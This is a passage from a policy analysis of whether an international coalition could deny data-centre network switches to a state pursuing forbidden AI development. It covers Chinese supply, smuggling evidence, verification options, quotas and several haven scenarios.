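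Chinese accelerator and server makers are also building scale-up networks. Almost every major computing company at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Lenovo showed supernodes, and Sugon showed a system for 100,000 accelerators, described as the first of that size made in China. The accelerator designer Moore Threads has deployed a 10,000-accelerator cluster and is developing one with 100,000, according to Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026).

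These projects suggest that several Chinese companies know how to connect large clusters. They are weaker evidence that these companies can make switch chips, because a cluster of Chinese accelerators could use foreign ones. Alibaba's use of Cisco's 51.2-terabit chip shows that Chinese cloud companies can still buy some high-capacity American switch chips.

### Could Chinese foundries make enough switch chips?

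SMIC has limited capacity for advanced chips, which it has to divide among switches, accelerators and other products. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 wafers a month on its advanced processes in 2025. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a foundry makes many chips at once.

Huawei hasn't published the size of its switch chips or how many come out faulty, so this estimate of the share that switches would take assumes that the chips are the largest size a chip-making machine can print and that only one in three works. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips of that size, so each wafer gives about 20 good ones. The table applies this to a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. The first two rows are for an Ethernet network with 400 gigabits per accelerator, divided into eight planes as DeepSeek's is.

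| Part of the cluster | Chips needed | Wafers | Share of one month's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet network, 25.6-terabit chips | 7,800 | 390 | 0.8% |
| Ethernet network, 12.8-terabit chips | 21,900 | 1,100 | 2.2% |
| UnifiedBus switches inside CloudMatrix 384 systems | 116,700 | 5,800 | 12% |
| The Ascend 910C accelerators | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20% |

Each Ascend 910C contains two large pieces of silicon, which is why the last row has 200,000 chips. The figure in the UnifiedBus row is probably too high, since chips with a capacity of about 11 terabits should be smaller than the maximum size.

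The absolute numbers could be wrong by a large factor. SMIC's capacity has probably changed since 2025, and much of it goes to other products. But even if only one switch chip in 30 worked, the 25.6-terabit network would take about 3,900 wafers, or 8% of one month's capacity. The smaller Llama cluster's 1,440 chips would take about 72 wafers under the original assumption.

If Huawei used 390 wafers for switches instead of accelerators, it would give up about 3,900 Ascend 910Cs, enough for ten supernodes. That loss would matter while accelerators are scarce, but it would be small to a government that wants a haven to have a cluster.

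Memory is another reason accelerators are the tighter limit. An Ascend 910C needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which China could not yet make reliably in 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million accelerators. Ordinary Ethernet switch chips don't need this memory, so a shortage would hold back only the accelerators. Xu has since announced that Huawei will use its own memory designs in the Ascend 950.

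In 2025, most 910C accelerators contained TSMC silicon that Huawei had obtained through another company despite the American restrictions. Huawei's UnifiedBus switch chips may have come from TSMC by a similar route. If they did, the supply of switch chips is less secure than it looks, and the 1,000 supernodes are weaker evidence of what SMIC can make.

Demand inside China also limits exports. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Huawei admits its chip production is still limited. It cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will supply 86% of China's AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, according to ITPro. A haven that wanted Ascend supernodes would have to compete with customers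 like DeepSeek. An order for only a few thousand Ethernet switches would take up much less of Huawei's production.

### Huawei switches and Nvidia GPUs

A haven could connect Nvidia servers with Huawei's Ethernet switches, because an Ethernet switch forwards packets by their addresses, regardless of which company made the accelerator. The servers would need network cards that can run Ethernet. The scale-out network in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 also runs on Ethernet, using the RoCE protocol so that it can exchange data with other companies' systems.

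Some advanced features may not work. For example, Huawei advertises a method that spreads individual packets over many paths, but older Nvidia network cards don't fully support it. The haven could instead keep each flow on one path and tune the network as Meta did, perhaps with Huawei's help.

Huawei's switches can't replace NVLink switches, because a GPU's NVLink ports don't work with Ethernet or UnifiedBus. This would matter mainly to a haven that had NVL72 computing nodes but no switch trays.

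A haven could also buy whole supernodes from Huawei, which would supply the accelerators, the scale-up network and the optical links together. An American refusal to sell any of these would then have little effect. Xu said that customers could connect supernodes over their existing Ethernet switches, using a version of UnifiedBus that runs on Ethernet. The haven could therefore combine new Huawei supernodes with old switches from anywhere.

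### Would Beijing sell if China joined the coalition?

If China helped lead the coalition, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, it would have a strong reason to refuse to supply a haven. China would be giving up dangerous AI development at home, and a haven that continued such development with Chinese equipment would make that sacrifice less worthwhile.

Beijing could fairly easily order a halt to Chinese sales to havens, because Huawei makes most of the relevant Chinese equipment. If Huawei and the four American designers all refused to sell, a haven would have few other suppliers of large new switch chips. It would have to rely on small designers, second-hand equipment and switches that had already left the factory.

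China might still resist a broad rule. Huawei sells Ethernet switches to supermarkets, banks and telephone companies, and a threshold low enough to stop a determined haven would cover many of those sales. American companies would face the same rule, but Huawei has been trying to win customers abroad and might suspect that the threshold was meant to prevent that. Beijing would probably agree more readily to a ban on supernodes, whose purpose is obvious, than to licences for every switch above 12.8 terabits per second.

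The coalition would also have to notice if China quietly made an exception for a friendly country. Huawei could ship a few hundred switches as ordinary telecommunications equipment.

### What if China stayed outside?

If China stayed out of the treaty and continued the forbidden development, it would by definition be a haven, and by far the largest. It has its own accelerators, switches and foundries, so withholding American switches could raise its costs but could not limit the size of its clusters. Any sales to smaller havens would then be a secondary problem.

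China might instead stay out of the treaty but restrain its own AI development, or refuse to enforce other countries' rules. Either way, it would have several reasons to sell to a haven. Huawei says its AI strategy is to make money from hardware, and at the Barcelona trade show it offered its supernodes to the world market as "a new option" (Huawei, 2026). Sales would also give Beijing influence over a haven that needed spare parts and technical support.

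China might decide not to supply a haven if it doesn't want another country to build very capable AI outside its control. Beijing could also offer Washington to withhold equipment from a haven in return for looser controls on its own purchases. NDTV Profit reported that AI and chip export controls were expected to be among the main topics when Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in September 2026.

Beijing could also keep scarce accelerators for Chinese customers but let Huawei export Ethernet switches, which take little foundry capacity and have many ordinary uses. A haven with a stockpile of Nvidia GPUs would then get the switches it lacked. Withholding American switches ought to have the most effect on such a haven, but Chinese exports would undo most of that effect.

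Techstrong IT reports that Chinese companies also make a significant share of the world's optical transceivers, which connect switches. If China sold to a haven, the coalition could not make up for its lack of control over switches by withholding transceivers.

### American pressure on buyers

The United States could try to discourage the haven, or companies that trade with it, from buying Chinese equipment. According to Techstrong IT, the Federal Communications Commission was drafting a rule in August 2026 to ban imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers, which are used in data centres. Officials hoped to publish the rule before the end of the year but could still change or drop it.

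The proposal would do little to keep equipment from a haven. It covers transceivers, not switches, and applies only to imports into the United States, so a company in another country could still buy whatever it wanted. If American data centres stopped buying the newest Chinese transceivers, the manufacturers might have more to sell elsewhere. The US government has encouraged its allies to adopt similar rules, but those would likewise protect the allies' own data centres and would not stop Chinese exports to countries outside the group.

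BIS had already warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A third-country cloud company that depends on American suppliers might therefore avoid Ascend supernodes. The warning was about AI chips, though, so it gives such a company much less reason to avoid ordinary Huawei Ethernet switches.

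Cooter suggests that Huawei's approach may be a way around such rules, because a cluster of many modest chips can be powerful enough for customers while each chip attracts less attention from regulators. A coalition that wanted to deter buyers would therefore have to look at whole systems, including their networks.

Pressure of this kind works best on companies with something to lose in the United States, such as banks, shipping companies and international cloud providers. These companies could make it harder for a haven to pay for Chinese equipment or have it delivered. The haven's government would already have accepted a conflict with the coalition, so it would have little reason to turn down Huawei's switches if they were the best it could get.

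## Could a refusal to sell switches be enforced against a haven?

A coalition could stop open sales of switches to a haven, but it would struggle to stop secret ones. The 60-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B needs about 433 switches with 51.2-terabit chips. In mid-2025, manufacturers shipped that much capacity in 800-gigabit switches in less than a day. No coalition has tried to keep switches from a haven, so the evidence comes from market research on ordinary switch sales, American investigations of AI chips smuggled to China, and proposals for verifying AI agreements.

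### How large a share of world shipments would a haven need?

Crehan Research's *Data Center Ethernet Switch Market Surpasses $20 Billion and 100 Million Ports* (2025) puts 2024 sales of data-centre switch ports at more than 100 million, but that total combines slow and fast ports. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching* is more useful because it estimates how much capacity buyers worldwide installed at each speed in the second quarter of 2025. Its estimates are rough because IDC stopped publishing port counts in 2022.

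By these figures, 800-gigabit switches made up 20.6% of the capacity installed that quarter. That is about 3.2 million ports, or 50,000 switches with 64 ports each. (The article gives the total capacity in exabits per second, but only petabits fit its port count.) The number is plausible, since Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Analyst* reports that Arista alone was shipping nearly 3 million 800-gigabit ports a year.

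The table compares several clusters with a full year of sales at that rate.

| Cluster | Switches needed | Share of a year's 800-gigabit capacity | Share of a year's capacity at 100 gigabits or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 accelerators at 400 Gb/s | 192 of 51.2 Tb/s | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 18,478 accelerators at 400 Gb/s | 433 of 51.2 Tb/s | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 accelerators at 400 Gb/s | 3,900 of 51.2 Tb/s | 2% | 0.4% |
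| 18,478 accelerators at 100 Gb/s | 2,890 of 3.2 Tb/s | None needed | 0.02% |

These shares have probably shrunk since. Buyers spent $32.5 billion on data-centre Ethernet switches in 2025, of which 16.4%, or about $5.3 billion, went on 800-gigabit switches (IDC, 2026). IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching as 1Q26 Market Surges 39.8%* (2026) implies about $3.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone. If the price per port stayed the same, the Llama cluster would now need less than 0.1% of a year's 800-gigabit capacity.

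A haven would need a similar share of the world's accelerators. The 18,478 H100s are 0.09% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in existence. Their servers and network would cost about $580 million. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts sales of GPU servers at $87.4 billion for that quarter, so the cluster would take about 0.17% of a year's spending at that rate. The shares of switches and accelerators are close because most of the fastest switches go into AI clusters.

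Switches are also easier to divert because older models are good enough and many switches are already in use. Buyers installed roughly 30 million 100-gigabit ports in that same quarter of 2025, and the slower version of the Llama cluster needs about 92,000. Converge Digest's *Crehan* (2024) put the number of data-centre switch ports in use at more than 400 million in January 2024, although many are slower than 100 gigabits.

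Switches are also a small part of a cluster's cost, so a haven could pay a smuggler several times the normal price without adding much to the total. Dividing IDC's revenue for 2025 by The Next Platform's port estimate gives about $400 per 800-gigabit port, or $27,000 for a 64-port switch. All 433 switches would then cost about $12 million, roughly 2% of the cost of the cluster.

### What smuggled AI chips show

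Smugglers have already moved far more accelerators than a haven would need. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and 36 times the number the Llama run needs.

Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways. On the export side, it added up alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the amount each one sells. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, a guess based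 partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

If the same 3% of a year's 800-gigabit switches were diverted, they could connect about 150,000 accelerators at full speed. A small haven would not have China's network of dealers, so it would probably get far fewer switches, but it would also need far fewer.

In the largest case to reach court, American prosecutors allege that a group arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The Justice Department says servers worth at least $510 million went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025 (Asia Times, 2026). That is nearly the cost of the whole Llama cluster. The group allegedly showed the manufacturer's inspectors replicas that did not work.

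The other prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest may have gone to China, but this is unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

The authorities acted slowly. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. American agents and Singapore's police then inspected its sites, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia opened their own inquiries. BIS did not require licences for AI chips going to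 those two countries, and three others where it saw a high risk of diversion, until November 2026. A haven could assemble a cluster and finish a 60-day training run in much less time than that.

Much smaller shipments also get through. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used trade records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, slightly more than the Llama cluster's switches would cost.

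None of these investigations documents anyone diverting only switches for an AI cluster. The US Department of Justice has described another scheme, in which buyers allegedly concealed whom they were buying for, but it also involved Nvidia GPUs. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that diverting switches would be difficult, because most switches need no licence for most destinations. Someone who resells them abroad therefore usually breaks no rule, and prosecutors have nothing to investigate.

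Fortune (2026) reports that microcontrollers, the small chips that run simple devices, still reach Russia and turn up in its cruise missiles despite aggressive controls. Data-centre switches cost far more and are easier to trace, but they also have many lawful buyers and pass through many intermediaries.

### Which safeguards would work for switches?

Manufacturers' inspections would probably catch less. Epoch AI mentions a $120 million GPU order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia. All the switches in the Llama cluster would cost a tenth as much, and the haven could divide the order among several front companies. The alleged use of replicas also suggests that a visit can fail. A replica switch would only need to look real if the inspector did not plug anything in.

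Comparing a customer's purchases with the equipment at its sites is more promising. This exposed the gap at Megaspeed because Nvidia knew what the company had imported and could count what was at its sites. Nvidia could do the same for its own switches, as could Cisco for those it sells directly to cloud companies, but Broadcom could not because it sells only the chips.

Trade records would help only if they identified switches precisely enough. A restricted Nvidia GPU on its way to Hong Kong gives an investigator good reason to look further, but a switch on its way to a telephone company looks like normal trade until someone identifies the real buyer.

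Pressure on transit countries should work about as well for switches as for accelerators. Mint reports that under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or requiring more licences for AI chips. A country that wants accelerators would then have a reason to police its resellers, including those that sell switches. A coalition could also reduce paperwork by copying the rule's exception for American companies and exempting firms based in its member states if they report their shipments.

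### Can makers cut off support after delivery?

A coalition could forbid switch makers from sending a haven firmware updates, software licences and spare parts. This would do little damage during a single training run. A working switch normally keeps working without updates, and the haven could keep using a software version it had tested. It could also disconnect the switches' management ports from the internet so that the maker couldn't reach them.

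If a switch's own software stopped working without a renewed licence, the haven could install the open-source operating system SONiC on models that support it. SONiC would still need the chip designer's low-level software, but the haven could copy the version that came with the switch. It would mainly lose fixes for new faults and security holes.

A buyer who asks for SONiC would not stand out much. Dell'Oro Group's *800 Gbps Port Shipments to Quadruple in 2024, Despite Project Delays* forecast that 10–20% of switches at smaller cloud companies and large enterprises would run it by 2028. The forecast implies that most of these buyers will keep using the switch makers' own software, so a haven that buys second-hand switches from them may have to replace that software first.

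Withholding spares would matter more over several years. Published failure rates for individual switches are hard to apply to a haven, but Meta's record allows a rough estimate. Switches and cables caused 35 interruptions in 54 days of its Llama 3.1 run. At that rate, the slightly larger 18,478-GPU cluster would have about 44 in 60 days. Even if each interruption destroyed a switch, the haven could replace them all by buying 10% more switches at the start. Faulty cables or transceivers probably caused many of Meta's interruptions, but its figure leaves out failures that did not stop the job.

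After the first run, the haven could repair some switches with parts from broken ones, or run the network with fewer spine switches and less bandwidth. Losing accelerator spares would probably hurt it sooner, because GPU problems interrupted Meta's training run seven times as often as switch and cable problems did.

### Could inspectors locate or count switches?

Several proposals for AI agreements would have inspectors track every accelerator from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the accelerators, their memory stacks and the machines needed to produce them. TSMC also makes the largest American switch chips, so inspectors could count those as they leave the factory. They couldn't run checks at the memory makers, though, because ordinary switch chips don't use those stacks.

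A register of the fastest switches would gain about 200,000 64-port switches a year at the mid-2025 rate, far fewer entries than a register of accelerators would need. Owners would have to report every sale, move and disposal, and inspectors could visit a sample. But if the register also covered 100-gigabit switches, it would gain nearly 4 million 32-port models a year, most of them for ordinary use. The register would also miss switches already in use unless their owners declared them.

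Automatic location checks would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features for accelerators, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Switch makers would have to start from scratch. The haven could remove a check in the operating system by replacing that system with SONiC, so the check would have to be built into the chip itself, and older switches would never have it.

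The coalition could look for the cluster instead of its switches. Satellites can detect data centres without the haven's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power 10,000 H100s need. In a test they cite, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The 18,478-GPU cluster would probably be visible, but a cluster of 8,192 GPUs might not be, especially if the haven tried to hide it.

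Satellites would not help find switches on their way to the cluster. Switches in storage use no power and need no cooling, so a warehouse full of them looks like any other warehouse. By the time a new data centre showed up in satellite images, its switches could already be in the country.

Reporting rules for network equipment could help the coalition find undeclared clusters in member states, but a haven would not have to report anything. A US executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. The coalition could set a much lower threshold and also ask owners to list their switches, which might reveal missing equipment.

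### Who else would pay?

How much a ban would hurt ordinary users depends on which switches the coalition withholds. A ban on switches with ports running at 800 gigabits per second or faster would mostly affect AI. Dell'Oro Group forecast in July 2025 that buyers would install nearly 90 million such ports over five years in front-end networks, which also carry ordinary cloud traffic, and more than three times as many in the networks that join accelerators.

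A ban that also covered 100-gigabit switches would affect nearly every modern data centre in the haven. Banks, hospitals and government offices would have to keep old equipment longer or pay more for replacements. A ban on switch chips in any product could also affect telephone companies, because some routers use the same kinds of chip. IDC estimates that Huawei has 25.4% of the world router market, so many of those companies would know of another supplier.

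American makers would lose little in sales. If the haven normally buys 1% of the world's data-centre Ethernet switches, it spends about $400 million a year at early 2026 sales rates. Other buyers would probably take the same equipment during the current shortage, which Dell'Oro expects to last at least another one to two years, according to Lightwave. After that, each lost sale would leave a little less money to develop the next generation of chips. But the largest cloud companies, which would still be customers, pay for most of that development.

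The same $400 million would mean more to Huawei. IDC puts Huawei's sales of all Ethernet switches at $895 million in the first quarter of 2026, so the haven's orders would raise them by about 11%. Other Chinese makers could benefit too. Cabling Installation & Maintenance reports that H3C shipped more than a million 400-gigabit ports in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of demand from large Chinese cloud companies. The Llama cluster would need about 5% as many ports. However, some H3C switches may contain foreign chips that a coalition could withhold.

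The larger risk is that buyers outside the haven would worry about their own supply and turn to Chinese makers. If a tenth of the world's spending on data-centre switches moved to those makers, they would gain about $4 billion a year, more than Huawei now earns from all its Ethernet switches. The coalition would then have strengthened the companies best able to supply the next haven.

### Would quotas and end-use licences spare ordinary users?

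Supporters of a ban could reply that ordinary users need only a few switches, which the coalition could let them buy freely. A hospital, for example, would never reach the annual allowance of 1,200 terabits per second considered earlier.

A haven could get around a refusal to sell switches by using 19 front companies, each posing as a small cloud provider and buying its full allowance once. Nineteen is not many, given that C4ADS traced 50 separate shipments of GPUs. With two years to prepare, the haven would need only ten.

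The coalition could close this gap by limiting the whole country instead of each buyer, but the haven's government could then take switches from its own civilian supply. Suppose the country normally bought 0.5% of the world's switching capacity at 100 gigabits or faster, and the coalition let it continue. The Llama cluster at full speed would use about a tenth of one year's quota, and the slower version about 4%. A government could free up that much by making its telephone and cloud companies postpone upgrades. To prevent this, the coalition would have to cut the quota far below normal use, which would hurt ordinary users.

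End-use licences have a similar problem. The coalition could license a telephone company's switches on condition that they stay in its network, but the haven's government could seize them or order the company to hand them over. Inspectors could discover this only if the same government let them in. The coalition could punish a breach by refusing further licences, though by then the haven might have all the switches it needed.

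These licences would work better outside the haven. A cloud company in a friendly country has a reputation and future orders to protect, and its government can send inspectors. Licences there could make it harder for a haven to buy through middlemen, while still letting lawful buyers get switches. So quotas and licences could spare most ordinary users outside the haven, but inside it the coalition would have to choose between sparing ordinary users and enforcing the limit.

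### A haven that already runs Nvidia racks

Suppose a haven has ten working clusters, each with 2,048 GPUs as fast as H100s and a complete network. Refusing to sell it accelerators would keep it from growing beyond 20,480 GPUs, but refusing to sell it switches would leave all ten clusters running. At 40% of peak speed, any one cluster could exceed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks.

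The refusal could make a difference if the haven wanted to join its clusters. One cluster would need about 18 months for the Llama run, while all ten together would need less than two months. But with one seventh of full bandwidth between clusters, as in Meta's Llama 3 network, the top tier would need only about 23 switches of 51.2 terabits per second, if the existing switches had enough free ports. The coalition would have to stop a shipment worth about $600,000. Even if it succeeded, the haven could try to join the clusters through their slower front-end networks.

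Without replacement switches, the network would slowly degrade. GPUs cause more interruptions than switches, so the refusal to sell accelerators would probably cause most of the damage, and sooner. The main exception is an NVL72 cabinet whose NVLink switch trays fail. In this haven, withholding switches would delay a merger and make repairs harder, but it would prevent very little that withholding accelerators didn't already prevent.

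### A haven with accelerators but no network

Withholding switches would help most against a haven that already has 18,478 H100s in eight-GPU servers, perhaps bought in small lots from many owners, but has nothing to connect them. Refusing to sell accelerators would come too late, because the haven already has the chips. One of these servers working alone at 40% of peak speed would need about ten years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

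If the coalition could keep out every suitable switch, it would therefore prevent the Llama run. In practice, the haven would have three ways to get a network:

- It could smuggle in 433 modern switches. A dealer with an established route might deliver them within weeks, while a haven starting from nothing might need several months to set up companies and find sellers.
- It could collect about 2,890 used 100-gigabit switches. These would be easier to find, but the haven would have to test and configure many more boxes, and the training run would take about 71 days instead of 60.
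- It could buy Ethernet switches from Huawei or another Chinese maker, if Beijing allowed it. The refusal would then cause little more delay than an ordinary change of supplier.

The time estimates for smuggling are guesses, since no one has published how long it takes to smuggle this many switches. They suggest a delay of months rather than years. If the servers also lacked fast network cards, the haven would need thousands of those too, and getting them might take longer than getting the switches.

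A haven with 100,000 accelerators would have more trouble. It would need about 3,900 51.2-terabit switches, or 2% of a year's 800-gigabit capacity at the mid-2025 rate. To buy them in one year under the allowance for small buyers, it would need nearly 170 front companies. Orders on that scale would give investigators many more chances to notice the scheme. The haven might run several smaller clusters instead, or accept much less bandwidth between them. A refusal to sell switches could thus limit the largest training runs for some time, even if it could not prevent runs the size of Llama's.

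### A haven that buys complete Huawei systems

Fifty CloudMatrix 384 systems would give a haven 19,200 accelerators. If China stayed outside the coalition, Huawei could supply the systems with all their switches, software and spare parts, so an American refusal to sell switches or accelerators would not stop the purchase.

If China joined, it could refuse to sell whole systems, withholding the accelerators and switches together. A separate ban on switches would then matter only to a haven that had bought systems earlier and not yet connected them. The ban could keep the haven from combining them for a very large run, at least until the haven found other Ethernet switches. But each system joins 384 accelerators. If these were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of peak speed, a single system would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 11 weeks without any external switches.
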